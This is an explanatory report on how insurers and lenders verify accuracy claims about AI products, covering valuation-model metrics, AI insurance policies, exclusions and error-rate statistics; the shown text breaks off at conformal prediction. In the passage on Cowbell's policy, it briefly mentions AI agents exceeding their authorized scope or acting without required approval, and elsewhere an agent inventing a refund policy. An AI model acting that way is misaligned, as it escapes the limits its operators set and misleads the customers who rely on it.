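# How insurers and lenders check performance claims about AI products

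## What a performance claim is and why insurers and lenders must check it

A performance claim is a testable statement about how well an AI product does its task. Makers put these claims in advertisements, sales contracts, insurance applications and loan papers. When a claim turns out to be false, the company that loses money may be an insurer that promised to pay if the product failed, or a lender that financed its maker. Both therefore have a reason to check the claim before they commit. Insurers call this work underwriting, which includes deciding whether to take on a risk, on what terms and at what price. Lenders, buyers and investors call it due diligence.

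The maker of an automated valuation model, which estimates what a house is worth, might claim that its estimates are within 10% of the final sale price. In a March 2026 Royal Gazette article, *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic gave this as an example of a promise his firm might cover. His other examples were a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects and a fraud detector that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

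### Making the claim checkable

Nobody can check the valuation claim as it stands, because it doesn't say how often the model has to be right. The usual solution is to report P10, the share of valuations that satisfy |V − S| / S ≤ 0.10, where V is the model's valuation and S is the sale price. For example, the property-data company ATTOM claims that about 70% of its valuations come within 10% of the sale price.

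P10 treats all errors above 10% alike. Suppose two models each value 100 houses, and each is off by 5% on 90 of them. The first is off by 12% on the other ten, the second by 50%. Both have a P10 of 90% and a median error of 5%, and only their mean errors differ (5.7% against 9.5%). *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods*, which Ulch wrote for the valuation firm Clear Capital, warns lenders about this limitation. It also recommends checking the hit rate, the share of addresses for which the model returns a value. A vendor can raise its P10 by having the model return no value for difficult houses.

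The population a model is tested on matters even more than the metric. Zillow, the US property website, publishes accuracy tables for its own consumer model. In July 2025 that model came within 10% of the sale price for 95.39% of homes on the market but only 62.71% of homes off the market, because a listing carries information about the eventual price. Among off-market homes, the figure ranged from 80.03% in Las Vegas to 45.67% in Pittsburgh. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (2026), a guide for home sellers, shows that the gap remained in August 2026, when Zillow's median error was 1.78% on the market and 7.20% off it. A vendor with a model like this could truthfully quote the 95% figure to a bank that mostly refinances existing mortgages, but the bank would learn very little about its own loans because those houses are not for sale.

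A product can be much less accurate for its users than advertised. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, and that Workado had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic text. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any accuracy claim at the time it makes the claim.

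A performance claim also depends on the period it covers, which for ATTOM's 70% is three years of sales. Kennedy (2023), whose company AVMetrics tests valuation models for lenders, suggested to US regulators that vendors compute P10 by region from the last six months of sales and refresh it regularly. Kennedy considers the result reliable for the short term if the region has 200 to 300 sales. A longer period gives a steadier number but hides a recent drop in accuracy. If a model scores 70% for 33 months and 50% for the next three, its three-year average is still about 68%. The drop may be due to what the trade calls drift, a change after deployment in a model's inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes past accuracy a poor guide.

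Ground truth is the real outcome against which a tester scores the model. Ulch points out that most vendors can look up final sale prices, and that models train on them. The contract price on a pending sale is harder to find, though a vendor can estimate it closely from the asking price. Ulch prefers an appraiser's valuation for a refinancing, which is well hidden from the vendor, although it is an opinion. Kennedy uses actual sales between unrelated parties and keeps the prices from the vendors. Both work for firms with something to sell here. For a claim about sale prices, Kennedy's choice seems the natural one, provided that the prices stay hidden. A Freddie Mac paper for mortgage lenders suggests a practical way to keep them hidden, which is to test on sales that are still in progress or too recent to appear in public records.

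A claim about house prices is easier to check than a claim that a system detects 95% of defects, because checking the second claim requires somebody to find the defects the system missed.

The last question is who should measure a model's performance. Kennedy notes that vendors' figures are not comparable when they pick their own test sets. In Kennedy's tests, every vendor receives the same list of addresses at the same moment, without prices, and returns its valuations within 48 hours. US regulators now require mortgage lenders to keep quality controls on valuation models, including random sample testing and protection against manipulated data. According to MBA NewsLink, a lender may do the testing itself or hire a third party. Kennedy doubts that any but the largest lenders can do it alone, since it takes a large and continuing investment in data.

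With these details filled in, the claim might be that between 1 January and 30 June 2027, at least 90% of the model's valuations will fall within 10% of the price in the county record. The claim would cover single-family houses in Florida on which the lender makes purchase loans. The model would have to return a value for at least 95% of the addresses, and an outside tester who withholds the prices would count the results. The 90% is the guaranteed threshold, the level of the metric below which a guarantee or policy pays. Mosaic sets this threshold separately for each model and writes it into the policy, according to The Royal Gazette.

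### Claims that nobody can check

"Enterprise-grade" cannot be rewritten this way, because no outcome would prove it wrong. "Safe" is a little better, since a vendor could replace it with a maximum rate of harmful answers on a stated set of questions. That would be a new and much narrower claim, however.

Courts draw the line in about the same place. In *Purple Innovation, LLC v. Photon Interactive UK Limited*, a dispute over a mattress company's website, the developer had called itself an industry leader that could easily do the work. Hughes dismissed the fraud claim in February 2025 because only facts that can be "measured or known" could support it. The developer's boasts were puffery, the legal term for sales talk that nobody may rely on. California courts have reasoned similarly about software. Mondaq's *Non-Actionable Puffery Or Actionable Fraud* quotes one judge who said the question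 is how specific the claim is, and Shearman's *Northern District Of California Dismisses Putative Class Action* reports that another treated "cutting-edge" and "leading" as puffery.

In the mattress case, the contract stated that neither side relied on anything outside it, and Hughes considered that enough on its own to defeat the fraud claim. Under such a clause, a customer may be unable to rely on even a precise accuracy figure from a sales presentation unless the contract repeats it.

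### Who loses money

Suppose a mortgage lender buys the valuation model and lends 80% of each valuation. The model values a house at $500,000 when it would sell for $400,000, so the lender lends $400,000. The borrower stops paying, and the lender sells the house for $400,000, spends $30,000 on the sale and loses $30,000. With a correct valuation, it would have lent $320,000 and recovered everything. It would also have recovered everything with a valuation of $440,000, at the limit of the 10% tolerance, because the $370,000 left after the sale would have covered the $352,000 loan. The lender loses money only if the model overvalues a house and the borrower defaults, so a bad model can go unnoticed for years while borrowers keep paying.

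The customer loses first. If the vendor has promised compensation, the loss moves to the vendor, and if the vendor has insured that promise, most of the loss moves to the insurer. The insurer may have passed part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Some insurers also let a managing general agent choose and price risks. This firm writes policies in the insurer's name and usually earns a commission, so the party making the check has little of its own capital at stake. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes another division of roles, in which Mosaic underwrites and distributes its AI cover while a unit of the German reinsurer Munich Re supplies the technical foundation. An auditor or outside tester collects a fee and bears none of these losses unless somebody sues it.

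An insurance policy sets how much of a loss the policyholder and the insurer each pay. The premium is the price of the cover. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose the vendor pays a $60,000 premium for a policy with a $100,000 deductible and a limit of $2 million on top of it. P10 turns out to be 84%, so the vendor owes the lender $700,000 under its guarantee. The vendor pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $600,000. If the vendor had owed $3 million, the insurer would have paid $2 million and the vendor would have had to pay the other $1 million, including the deductible. The lender would have lost any part of that $1 million the vendor couldn't pay.

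This is an indemnity policy, which repays a loss that has occurred. A parametric policy pays a fixed amount when a measured event happens. It might pay $50,000 for every percentage point by which P10 falls short of 90%. If P10 were 84%, it would pay $300,000, whether the actual loss was $700,000 or nothing. Nobody has to prove a loss, and the money can come quickly, but the payment may not match the loss. Performance cover for AI can combine the two. Mosaic's policy pays when there is a measured shortfall, and Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* (2026) adds that nobody has to allege negligence. But it pays whatever the vendor owes its customer under their contract, so it is still an indemnity policy.

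A company can also insure a model it uses itself. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this "own damages" cover and separates it from cover for a vendor's guarantee. Munich Re's *aiSelf* gives the example of a regional bank that replaces its property valuers with its own model. Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This condition is harder to check than P10, because the sale price alone does not show what a human valuer would have said.

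### Three meanings of "warranty"

The valuation claim can appear as a warranty in three different documents, and the word means something different in each.

In a sales contract, a warranty is the seller's promise to the customer. Under New York's law on the sale of goods, New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), a seller creates a warranty by stating any fact about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even without using the word "warranty". Opinion or praise alone does not create one. The policy described above insures a vendor warranty of this kind, with a stated remedy. Some vendors also use these warranties to signal quality.

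In an insurance policy, a warranty is a promise the policyholder makes to the insurer. An AI vendor might warrant, for example, that it retrains its model every quarter. Section 33 of the UK's Marine Insurance Act 1906, headed *Nature of warranty*, requires exact compliance whether or not the promise matters to the risk, and courts applied the rule to every type of insurance. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Summary of Responses to Third Consultation Paper* (2013) gives the case of a policyholder who promises to have a burglar alarm serviced within one week and takes two. Under the law at the time, the insurer was free of all later claims, even though the alarm by then worked. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a breach suspends cover only until the policyholder puts it right. A vendor that retrained its model a month late would have no cover for what went wrong in that month,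 but would be covered again afterwards.

In a loan agreement, "representations and warranties" are statements of fact by the borrower about itself and its business. Olshan's *Negotiating Loan Documents for Borrowers* explains that they make the borrower legally responsible for the accuracy of what it tells the lender. Agreements for the sale of a company contain similar statements by the seller. CLIC's *Representations and warranties* describes how a loan agreement often repeats them at set times, such as each request for money or the start of each interest period. So if a vendor states in January that its P10 is above 90%, and the figure has dropped to 84% when the vendor asks for more money in July, the lender may be able to refuse. A false statement is often also an event of default, which lets the lender demand early repayment of the whole loan.

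### Adverse selection and moral hazard

One reason an insurer can't take the claim on trust and charge everyone an average price is adverse selection, the tendency of the worst risks to buy cover most eagerly when the insurer cannot tell risks apart. In a simple example, 100 vendors all advertise a P10 of 90%. Fifty have tested their models well and each face a 2% chance per year of a $1 million loss, so their expected loss is $20,000. The other fifty have not, and each face a 10% chance, so their expected loss is $100,000. An insurer that cannot distinguish them must charge each vendor $60,000 to break even. That is three times the careful vendors' expected loss, so many of them decline. If all of them do, the insurer collects $60,000 from each remaining vendor and pays out $100,000 on average.

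The argument assumes that vendors know whether they are careless. Some probably do not, and careless vendors who are unaware of it have no special reason to buy insurance, but the insurer still has to guess at the price. In either case, the insurer can address the problem by checking each model's record. Mosaic asks for historical data that compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and uses them to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic.

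Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a party has less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. Suppose $30,000 a year spent on monitoring and retraining would cut a vendor's chance of a $1 million loss from 8% to 3%. Without insurance, the spending saves the vendor $50,000 in expected losses, so a sensible vendor pays for it. With full cover at a fixed premium, the spending saves the vendor nothing. If the vendor stops, the insurer's expected payout rises from $30,000 to $80,000.

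Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that the danger grows with the policy limit and lists the insurer's tools against it, including deductibles, individual pricing, monitoring and refusal to pay when the policyholder breaks the terms. In the example, the spending lowers the chance of a loss by five percentage points, so it is worth $30,000 to the vendor only if the deductible is at least $600,000. Few vendors would want a $1 million policy with a deductible that high. A premium discount of more than $30,000 for vendors that keep up the work would also be effective, but the insurer would have to check that they do.

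### The lender's position

A bank that lends to the vendor takes a different risk. Suppose it lends $1 million for a year at 10% and would recover $200,000 if the vendor failed. The bank earns $100,000 if the vendor succeeds, however valuable the vendor becomes, and loses $800,000 if it fails. Leaving aside the bank's own costs, the loan breaks even when the chance of failure is about 11%. An investor who spends the same $1 million on shares that would be worth $20 million if the vendor succeeded can accept a 90% chance of losing everything and still make a profit on average.

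An inflated accuracy claim can therefore give the loan an expected loss while the shares remain a fair gamble. If the bank believes the chance of failure is 5%, it expects to make $55,000. If the true chance is 15%, because customers are about to discover that the model does not work, the bank should expect to lose $35,000.

An insurer's gain is also capped, at the premium. But the insurer in the example pays when the model misses its threshold, whereas the bank loses money only when the vendor cannot repay. Loyal customers may let a vendor repay in full even if its model is mediocre, but without sales it will default however good the model is. The bank therefore has less reason than the insurer to care about P10 for its own sake, and more reason to ask whether the vendor's revenue depends on it.

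## The insurance policies that pay when AI fails, and the exclusions

An insurance policy's trigger, the event that makes it pay, determines what the insurer has to check. If a policy pays when a valuation model's P10 falls below 90%, the insurer needs a good estimate of P10. If it pays when somebody sues the vendor, the insurer needs to know how likely a lawsuit is and what it might cost, which depend only partly on P10. Companies that sell AI cover describe it mostly in press releases, so the triggers and limits are better known than the detailed terms.

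### Policies that pay when a model misses its target

Munich Re has sold this kind of cover since 2018, when it insured a fraud-detection model, and now calls it aiSure. Vendors that have guaranteed their model's performance to customers buy the contractual-liability form. They usually already have technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), which covers customers' claims of faulty work. But tech E&O policies can exclude liability that exists only because the vendor promised it in a contract. If the valuation vendor guarantees 90%, delivers 84% and has not been negligent, it owes the lender money only because of the guarantee, and its tech E&O insurer may refuse to pay. Armilla, a Toronto firm that sells competing cover, tells vendors to ask their brokers whether this exclusion leaves their guarantees uninsured.

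A guarantee can set a threshold over many cases or cover every case. In Munich Re's example, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch all fraudulent transactions, and the insurer pays the loss from each one the model misses. Mosaic's example was a guarantee to catch 98%. Suppose a bank faces 1,000 fraudulent transactions a year, averaging $2,000 each, and the model misses 15. The model has caught 98.5%, so the insurer pays nothing under the 98% guarantee and $30,000 under the guarantee to catch everything. An insurer backing the stricter guarantee will pay something almost every year and mainly needs to know the average miss rate. An insurer backing the 98% guarantee needs to know how often the model will miss more than 2% in a year, which is harder to estimate.

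Munich Re illustrates the own-damages form with a car manufacturer that relies on AI for the final inspection and loses money if the error rate rises above an agreed level. To claim, the manufacturer would presumably have to show how many defective cars passed inspection, which it would learn only when the cars broke down or somebody inspected them again.

The 2026 partnership between Mosaic and Munich Re offers vendors up to 15 million of cover in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. According to Coverager, it leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to cyber and tech E&O policies. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the product already has claims experience because Munich Re sold the same cover for years without calling it AI insurance.

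These policies depend more directly on a performance claim than any others on sale. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect them to make up a shrinking share of AI cover as broader policies grow. Trout works for a company that sells the broader kind, but the prediction seems plausible because many uses of a general-purpose chatbot have no agreed metric to guarantee.

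### Policies that pay when somebody sues

aiSure also comes in forms that cover lawsuits over discrimination and copyright. Armilla's liability policy covers a wider range of suits. Armilla (2025) launched it in April 2025 with Chaucer and other underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The policy pays legal costs and liabilities when an AI system fails to perform as intended, or makes serious errors, and damage follows. Insurance Journal reports that it is open to US buyers for claims anywhere in the world, and that it grew out of a warranty product from the same two companies.

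"As intended" is much vaguer than a P10 of 90%. A vendor might advertise 95%, promise 90% in its contract and expect 85% internally, and any of these could count as what it intended. A precise figure in the contract will make it easier for the vendor to show that the model fell short, but it also helps a customer who sues.

In January 2026, Armilla (2026) raised the limit to $25 million per company. The policy now also covers wrong decisions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), leaks of confidential information through a model's answers, damage to other people's property, and fines that can legally be insured. Each policy comes with an independent certification of the buyer's system.

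When a company buys a separate AI policy, a single incident can involve both a hacker and a faulty model, and two insurers can each blame the risk the other covers. Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI, a pair of policies, in February 2026 to address this problem. Chaucer covers cyber incidents and technology failures, and Armilla covers AI liability. *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* (Araullo, 2026) reports limits of $10 million for cyber and $25 million or more for AI. Because the limits are separate, a large AI claim doesn't use up the cyber cover.

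The two policies divide a mixed loss by type of harm. Suppose an intruder breaks into the valuation vendor's server and corrupts the model's input data. Repairing the server costs $1 million, and the lender claims $3 million for loans it made on inflated valuations. The natural split would send the $1 million to Chaucer and the $3 million to Armilla. However, Armilla's launch announcement (2026) also describes the AI policy as covering losses "where no cyber event has occurred", and the break-in is a cyber event. The allocation rules would have to settle whether the AI policy still covers the $3 million, and a buyer should read them before signing.

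### Cover for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance to a certificate. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* gives the maximum cover as $50 million, which AIUC says other insurers back. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, bought the first policy based on AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, after its agents went through more than 5,000 adversarial tests.

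A buyer needs the certificate to get cover. To claim, the buyer has to show that an agent caused an insured loss, and losing the certificate is not enough. AIUC therefore needs to know how an agent behaves when people try to make it misbehave, and it can insure an agent that has no agreed accuracy figure.

On 1 January 2027, Cowbell, a US insurer for small and medium-sized businesses, will start selling a policy for companies that use AI agents. The policy is triggered by an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), this includes an AI tool that exceeds its authorized scope, acts without required approval, drifts, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. The policy can pay for the buyer's own losses as well as for lawsuits. For example, it may cover a large usage bill if an agent gets stuck in a loop.

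To show that an agent exceeded its scope, the buyer needs a record of that scope and a log of the agent's actions. A small business that set up an agent with a few sentences of instructions may have neither. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, adds that Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis. In the US, state regulators approve the wording and prices of most ordinary business insurance, but not those of non-admitted policies.

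### AI clauses in existing policies

An insurer can also add an AI clause, called an endorsement, to a customer's existing policy. The insurer Beazley introduced two in September 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). One covers the cost when a company voluntarily shuts down an AI system, and the other covers regulatory penalties. A company without cover for voluntary shutdowns has a financial reason to leave a faulty model running.

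Some cyber policies now state that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure, and that a payment instruction sent through a deepfake counts as fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that the limits on such clauses can be very low. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. These clauses don't cover losses from a model that is merely inaccurate, since the policyholder still has to prove a security failure or a fraud.

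Some other endorsements restore AI cover only under stated conditions, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. Others require the customer to disclose how it uses AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

| Policy | What makes it pay | Highest announced limit | What it leaves to other policies | What the buyer must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure and Mosaic, contractual liability | A model misses the performance its vendor guaranteed | 15 million (Mosaic) | Outages, data breaches, negligent deployment | The measured shortfall and the amount owed to the customer |
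| aiSure, own damages | A company's own model makes errors beyond an agreed level | Varies by policy | Lawsuits by others | The error rate and the resulting loss |
| Armilla liability | Somebody claims for damage after an AI system fails to perform as intended | $25 million | Under Vanguard AI, cyber incidents and technology failures | A claim, and the AI failure behind it |
| AIUC | A certified agent causes an insured loss | $50 million | Varies by policy | Certification first, then the loss and its cause |
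| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | Varies by policy | Losses without an AI Incident | What the agent was allowed to do and what it did |
| AI clauses in cyber policies | A security failure or fraud that involves AI | Often a small part of the main limit | Plain inaccuracy | The security failure or fraud |

Trout and colleagues say even $50 million is 10 to 100 times too small for the largest companies that deploy AI. They also call the products expensive and often narrow.

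### Silent cover

Most AI risk still falls under policies that neither name AI failures nor exclude them, which insurers call silent cover. For example, if a logistics company's AI platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, the company's cyber or property policy may pay for the lost business, according to Jones Day (2026).

The insurer in that example probably charged nothing for the risk. Trout and colleagues add that neither side knows whether the policy will pay until they have disputed a claim. They also say the insurer can't see how much AI risk it has taken on or learn from the claims, because the claims are scattered across many types of policy. They cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked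 different people different questions, but together they suggest that many underwriters have not looked very closely at how their policyholders manage AI risk.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC and Armilla, which both warn about silent cover, also sell explicit AI cover. However, Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI, though this figure doesn't measure the size of the losses.

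Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that their ordinary property and liability policies once covered hacking losses they had not priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber insurance.

### The 2026 exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Form CG 40 47 excludes all three when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

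These forms would hardly affect the valuation vendor. The lender lost money on a loan, which is none of the three kinds of injury, so general liability insurance would not normally have paid even without them. It is also debatable whether a valuation model is generative AI, because ISO's definition requires the "ability to create content or responses" and a single number might not count as a response.

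The insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is a much bigger problem for the vendor. It applies to errors and omissions policies and to policies that protect a company's directors. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A valuation model clearly fits this definition. The exclusion also applies to claims over any statements or representations about AI. If investors or customers sued the vendor for overstating its P10, a policy with this exclusion would probably not pay, even if the model had harmed nobody.

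Many insurers have filed such exclusions with state regulators. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* names AIG, Great American and Berkley, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no admitted product to replace the lost cover.

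These numbers may overstate how many insurers use the exclusions. An insurer needs approval before it can use one, but several have said they have no current plans to use theirs, according to Ropes & Gray. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The danger for policyholders is that an insurer with an approved exclusion can add it at the next renewal with little warning.

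### What "arising out of" means

Suppose a factory uses an AI vision system to inspect brake parts, and the system passes a whole batch of defective ones. A driver is injured and sues. The factory's insurer could say that the injury arose out of AI, because a working inspection would have caught the parts. The factory could answer that it arose out of bad metalwork, which would have been just as dangerous without any AI. (They might also argue about whether a system that only accepts or rejects parts is generative.)

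Policyholder Pulse, a blog that takes the policyholder's side, argues that the factory has a good chance of being covered. US courts generally read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and some have required payment where the injury could have happened independently of the excluded conduct. An insurer must usually defend the whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. So if the driver also alleges that the factory trained its staff poorly, the insurer may have to pay for the factory's whole defense despite the exclusion.

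Some insurers use broader wording. Hamilton's exclusion extends to claims "in any way involving" generative AI, and the law firm Haynes Boone notes how easily generative AI could be involved in the events behind a claim. For example, an engineer at the factory may have used a chatbot to draft the inspection manual. Policyholder Pulse argues that courts will not let an exclusion eliminate the cover that the customer paid for. That argument should get stronger as companies use AI more widely, and it is probably strongest for a company that sells only AI. But it is still uncertain how courts will apply the new exclusions.

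The definitions also don't distinguish between AI a company built and AI it bought, according to presenters quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The presenters think regulators may still demand more specific language.

A company that buys a separate AI policy to cover losses that its general policy excludes can still face a dispute over what caused a loss. Its general insurer may say that AI did, while its AI insurer says that a human did. Unless the two policies define the cause in the same way, both insurers could refuse to pay.

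### Failures of the base model

Many AI products run on a base model from another company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the enterprise market for such models, so a defect in one model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from base model failures for now, including outages, defects and hallucinations.

This exclusion would be very large for a company whose product is mostly a base model plus instructions. If its customer-service agent invents a refund policy, the cause might be the base model, the instructions or an outdated document the agent consulted. Trout and colleagues admit that it is often impossible to identify the cause without proper technical logs, and that the exclusion would then just move the uncertainty into the claims process. A buyer should therefore ask whether "hallucinations"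 in the list of covered losses includes those of the base model.

Even when the cause is clear, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about how many losses there were. Suppose one bad data update costs 40 of a vendor's customers $60,000 each, or $2.4 million in total. The vendor's policy has a deductible of $100,000 per loss and a limit of $2 million on top of it. If these are 40 losses, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they are one loss, the insurer pays $2 million and the vendor pays $400,000. Policies address this with aggregation clauses, which typically group "related" errors. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state outright whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

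### Can insurers not check the risk, or have they not priced it?

For ordinary business policies, the evidence mostly favors the second explanation. Chaucer keeps AI liability out of its cyber policies but backs Armilla's policy for the same risk. Its head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, said AI exposure was distorting "coverage lines it was never priced for". Lam made a similar point about the ISO forms, saying that without exclusions underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. Munich Re has insured model performance since 2018, so insurers can check at least some AI risks.

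However, a general liability insurer that collects a few thousand dollars from a shop can't afford to have somebody examine the shop's chatbot, so excluding AI is cheaper. A specialist could check the risk for a larger premium. The breadth of Berkley's exclusion fits this explanation, since the exclusion doesn't distinguish models with a long record from models with none.

Examining each policyholder doesn't solve the problem of shared base models, because an insurer could know every vendor's failure rate exactly and still be unable to pay if all the vendors fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 500 vendors, each with a 2% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it should expect about 10 claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the losses come from one base model with a 2% chance of failing each year, the average is still $10 million a year,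 but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in a year when the model fails.

Anthropic warned in its stock market listing filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Trout and colleagues think such risks are insurable, but only through separate arrangements such as a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds or government backing.

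## Estimating a model's error rate from its record

Munich Re first reviews how the vendor built the model and keeps it up to date, then estimates from the model's past predictions how likely it is to underperform. The estimate is reliable only if the coming year resembles the past. The review helps the insurer judge what would happen if it doesn't.

### Reviewing the vendor's process

A vendor starts by filling in a form about the use case, the type of model and how the vendor measures performance. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to their counterparts at the vendor. Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on the team, told Deighan and Diesinger that the team still examines every case individually (*Insuring Non-Determinism*, 2025). Prosiegel's slides for actuaries, *Insuring AI*, divide the review into the business problem, the data, the training, and the monitoring and updating of the model.

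Michael Berger, who headed the team at the time, told the research firm Emerj that the review also covers how people label outcomes and whether they will keep labelling them the same way. If a bank starts counting disputed purchases as fraud, its detector's miss rate may rise even though the detector hasn't changed.

A good record can be worthless if the vendor tested the model on the same houses it was trained on, because the model may have memorized their prices. It can also be worthless if the vendor has since replaced the model. If that happened in March, the predictions from January and February came from a different model. An insurer can't see either problem in a spreadsheet of valuations and sale prices, so it has to find out how the vendor separates training data from test data and which version made each prediction. Berger said that vendors lock a model's predictions and obtain the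 ground truth separately. Locking stops anyone from revising a prediction after the outcome is known, though a vendor may still choose which records to show.

During the review, Munich Re and the vendor also agree on the uses for which the model is valid, and the guarantee covers only those uses.

### How many cases the insurer needs

Suppose a fraud detector has caught all n frauds in its record. If its long-run catch rate were only 98% and each fraud were an independent trial, the chance of no misses would be 0.98ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when n reaches 149, so 149 known frauds without a miss support a claim of 98% detection at 95% confidence. A claim of 99.9%, a level that Munich Re has backed for card fraud, requires 2,995 frauds without a miss. Dividing 3 by the claimed miss rate gives a good approximation of the number of frauds needed.

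These figures are numbers of frauds, not transactions, so if one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, the vendor needs about 149,000 transactions to find 149 frauds, and someone must have identified which transactions were fraudulent. Bärnreuther said this is easy for card fraud, where there are thousands of attempts a day. A bank with 1,000 frauds a year would need about two months of data to support a claim of 98% and three years to support one of 99.9%.

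A few misses make a large difference:

| Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate, from 149 frauds | Frauds needed to support "detects 98%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 149 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 236 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 313 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 386 |

The detector missed three of 149 frauds, so it caught 98%, but the record supports a claim of only about 95%. A gap remains with larger samples. If the bank's detector misses 15 of 1,000 frauds in a year, it has caught 98.5%, and the record supports a claim of 97.7%. At that rate, the bank would need a little over two years of records to support a claim of 98%.

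The same arithmetic applies to house valuations. A region might have 250 sales, which Kennedy would consider enough for the short term. If 16 of the valuations fall outside the tolerance, P10 is 93.6% and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 9.6%, which is just low enough to support a claimed P10 of 90%.

No record, however long, can support a guarantee that a model will never make an error. Bärnreuther described a solar-power vendor that nevertheless guarantees to detect every fault with no false alarms. An insurer backing such a guarantee should expect to pay for some errors. It should estimate the rates of both missed faults and false alarms, because a detector that flags everything never misses a fault.

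Even when a model's long-run rate is well supported, its results next year may differ from that rate by chance. A detector with a long-run catch rate of exactly 98% has about a 44% chance of missing more than 20 of the next 1,000 frauds. An insurer would want the long-run rate to be comfortably above the guaranteed threshold, and the size of that margin affects the premium. Berger told Emerj that Munich Re estimates a probability distribution for the metric, which would include this chance variation.

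The assumption of independent trials is often wrong, because a model that fails on one case tends to fail on similar ones. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, poses each question with two sets of documents. The models were 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong after a wrong answer on the other as after a right answer. Suppose the 149 frauds are 50 schemes, each repeated about three times, and the detector always treats the copies alike. The record then amounts to about 50 independent trials, and even without a miss it supports a detection rate of only 94%.

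### Variation within the record

Prosiegel's slides list four parts of the performance data review: variation over time, variation across subsets, stress test results and the business outlook.

Some variation over time is chance. If a valuation model has a long-run P10 of 90% and the vendor records 100 sales a month, the monthly figure will have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so most months should fall between 84% and 96%. If the figures range from 70% to 100%, the model's accuracy probably depends on something that changes from month to month. The annual average is then much less certain than one would expect from 1,200 sales.

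Estimating the error rate separately for each subset of the record requires more data. To support a claim of 98% accuracy on each of ten types of fraud, an insurer would need 149 cases of each type with no errors. With ten types, one may also look bad by chance.

A natural stress test for a valuation model would be to run it on sales from a year when prices fell. The vendor would have to use a version trained only on earlier sales, because a version trained on sales from that year would already reflect the fall.

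### Conformal prediction

Counting misses gives an error rate for the cases in the record. An insurer may also want to estimate the error rate for houses that a particular lender is about to value, before their sale prices are known. Munich Re's researchers use conformal prediction for this problem. The method puts a range around a model's output so that the range contains the true outcome with a chosen probability.

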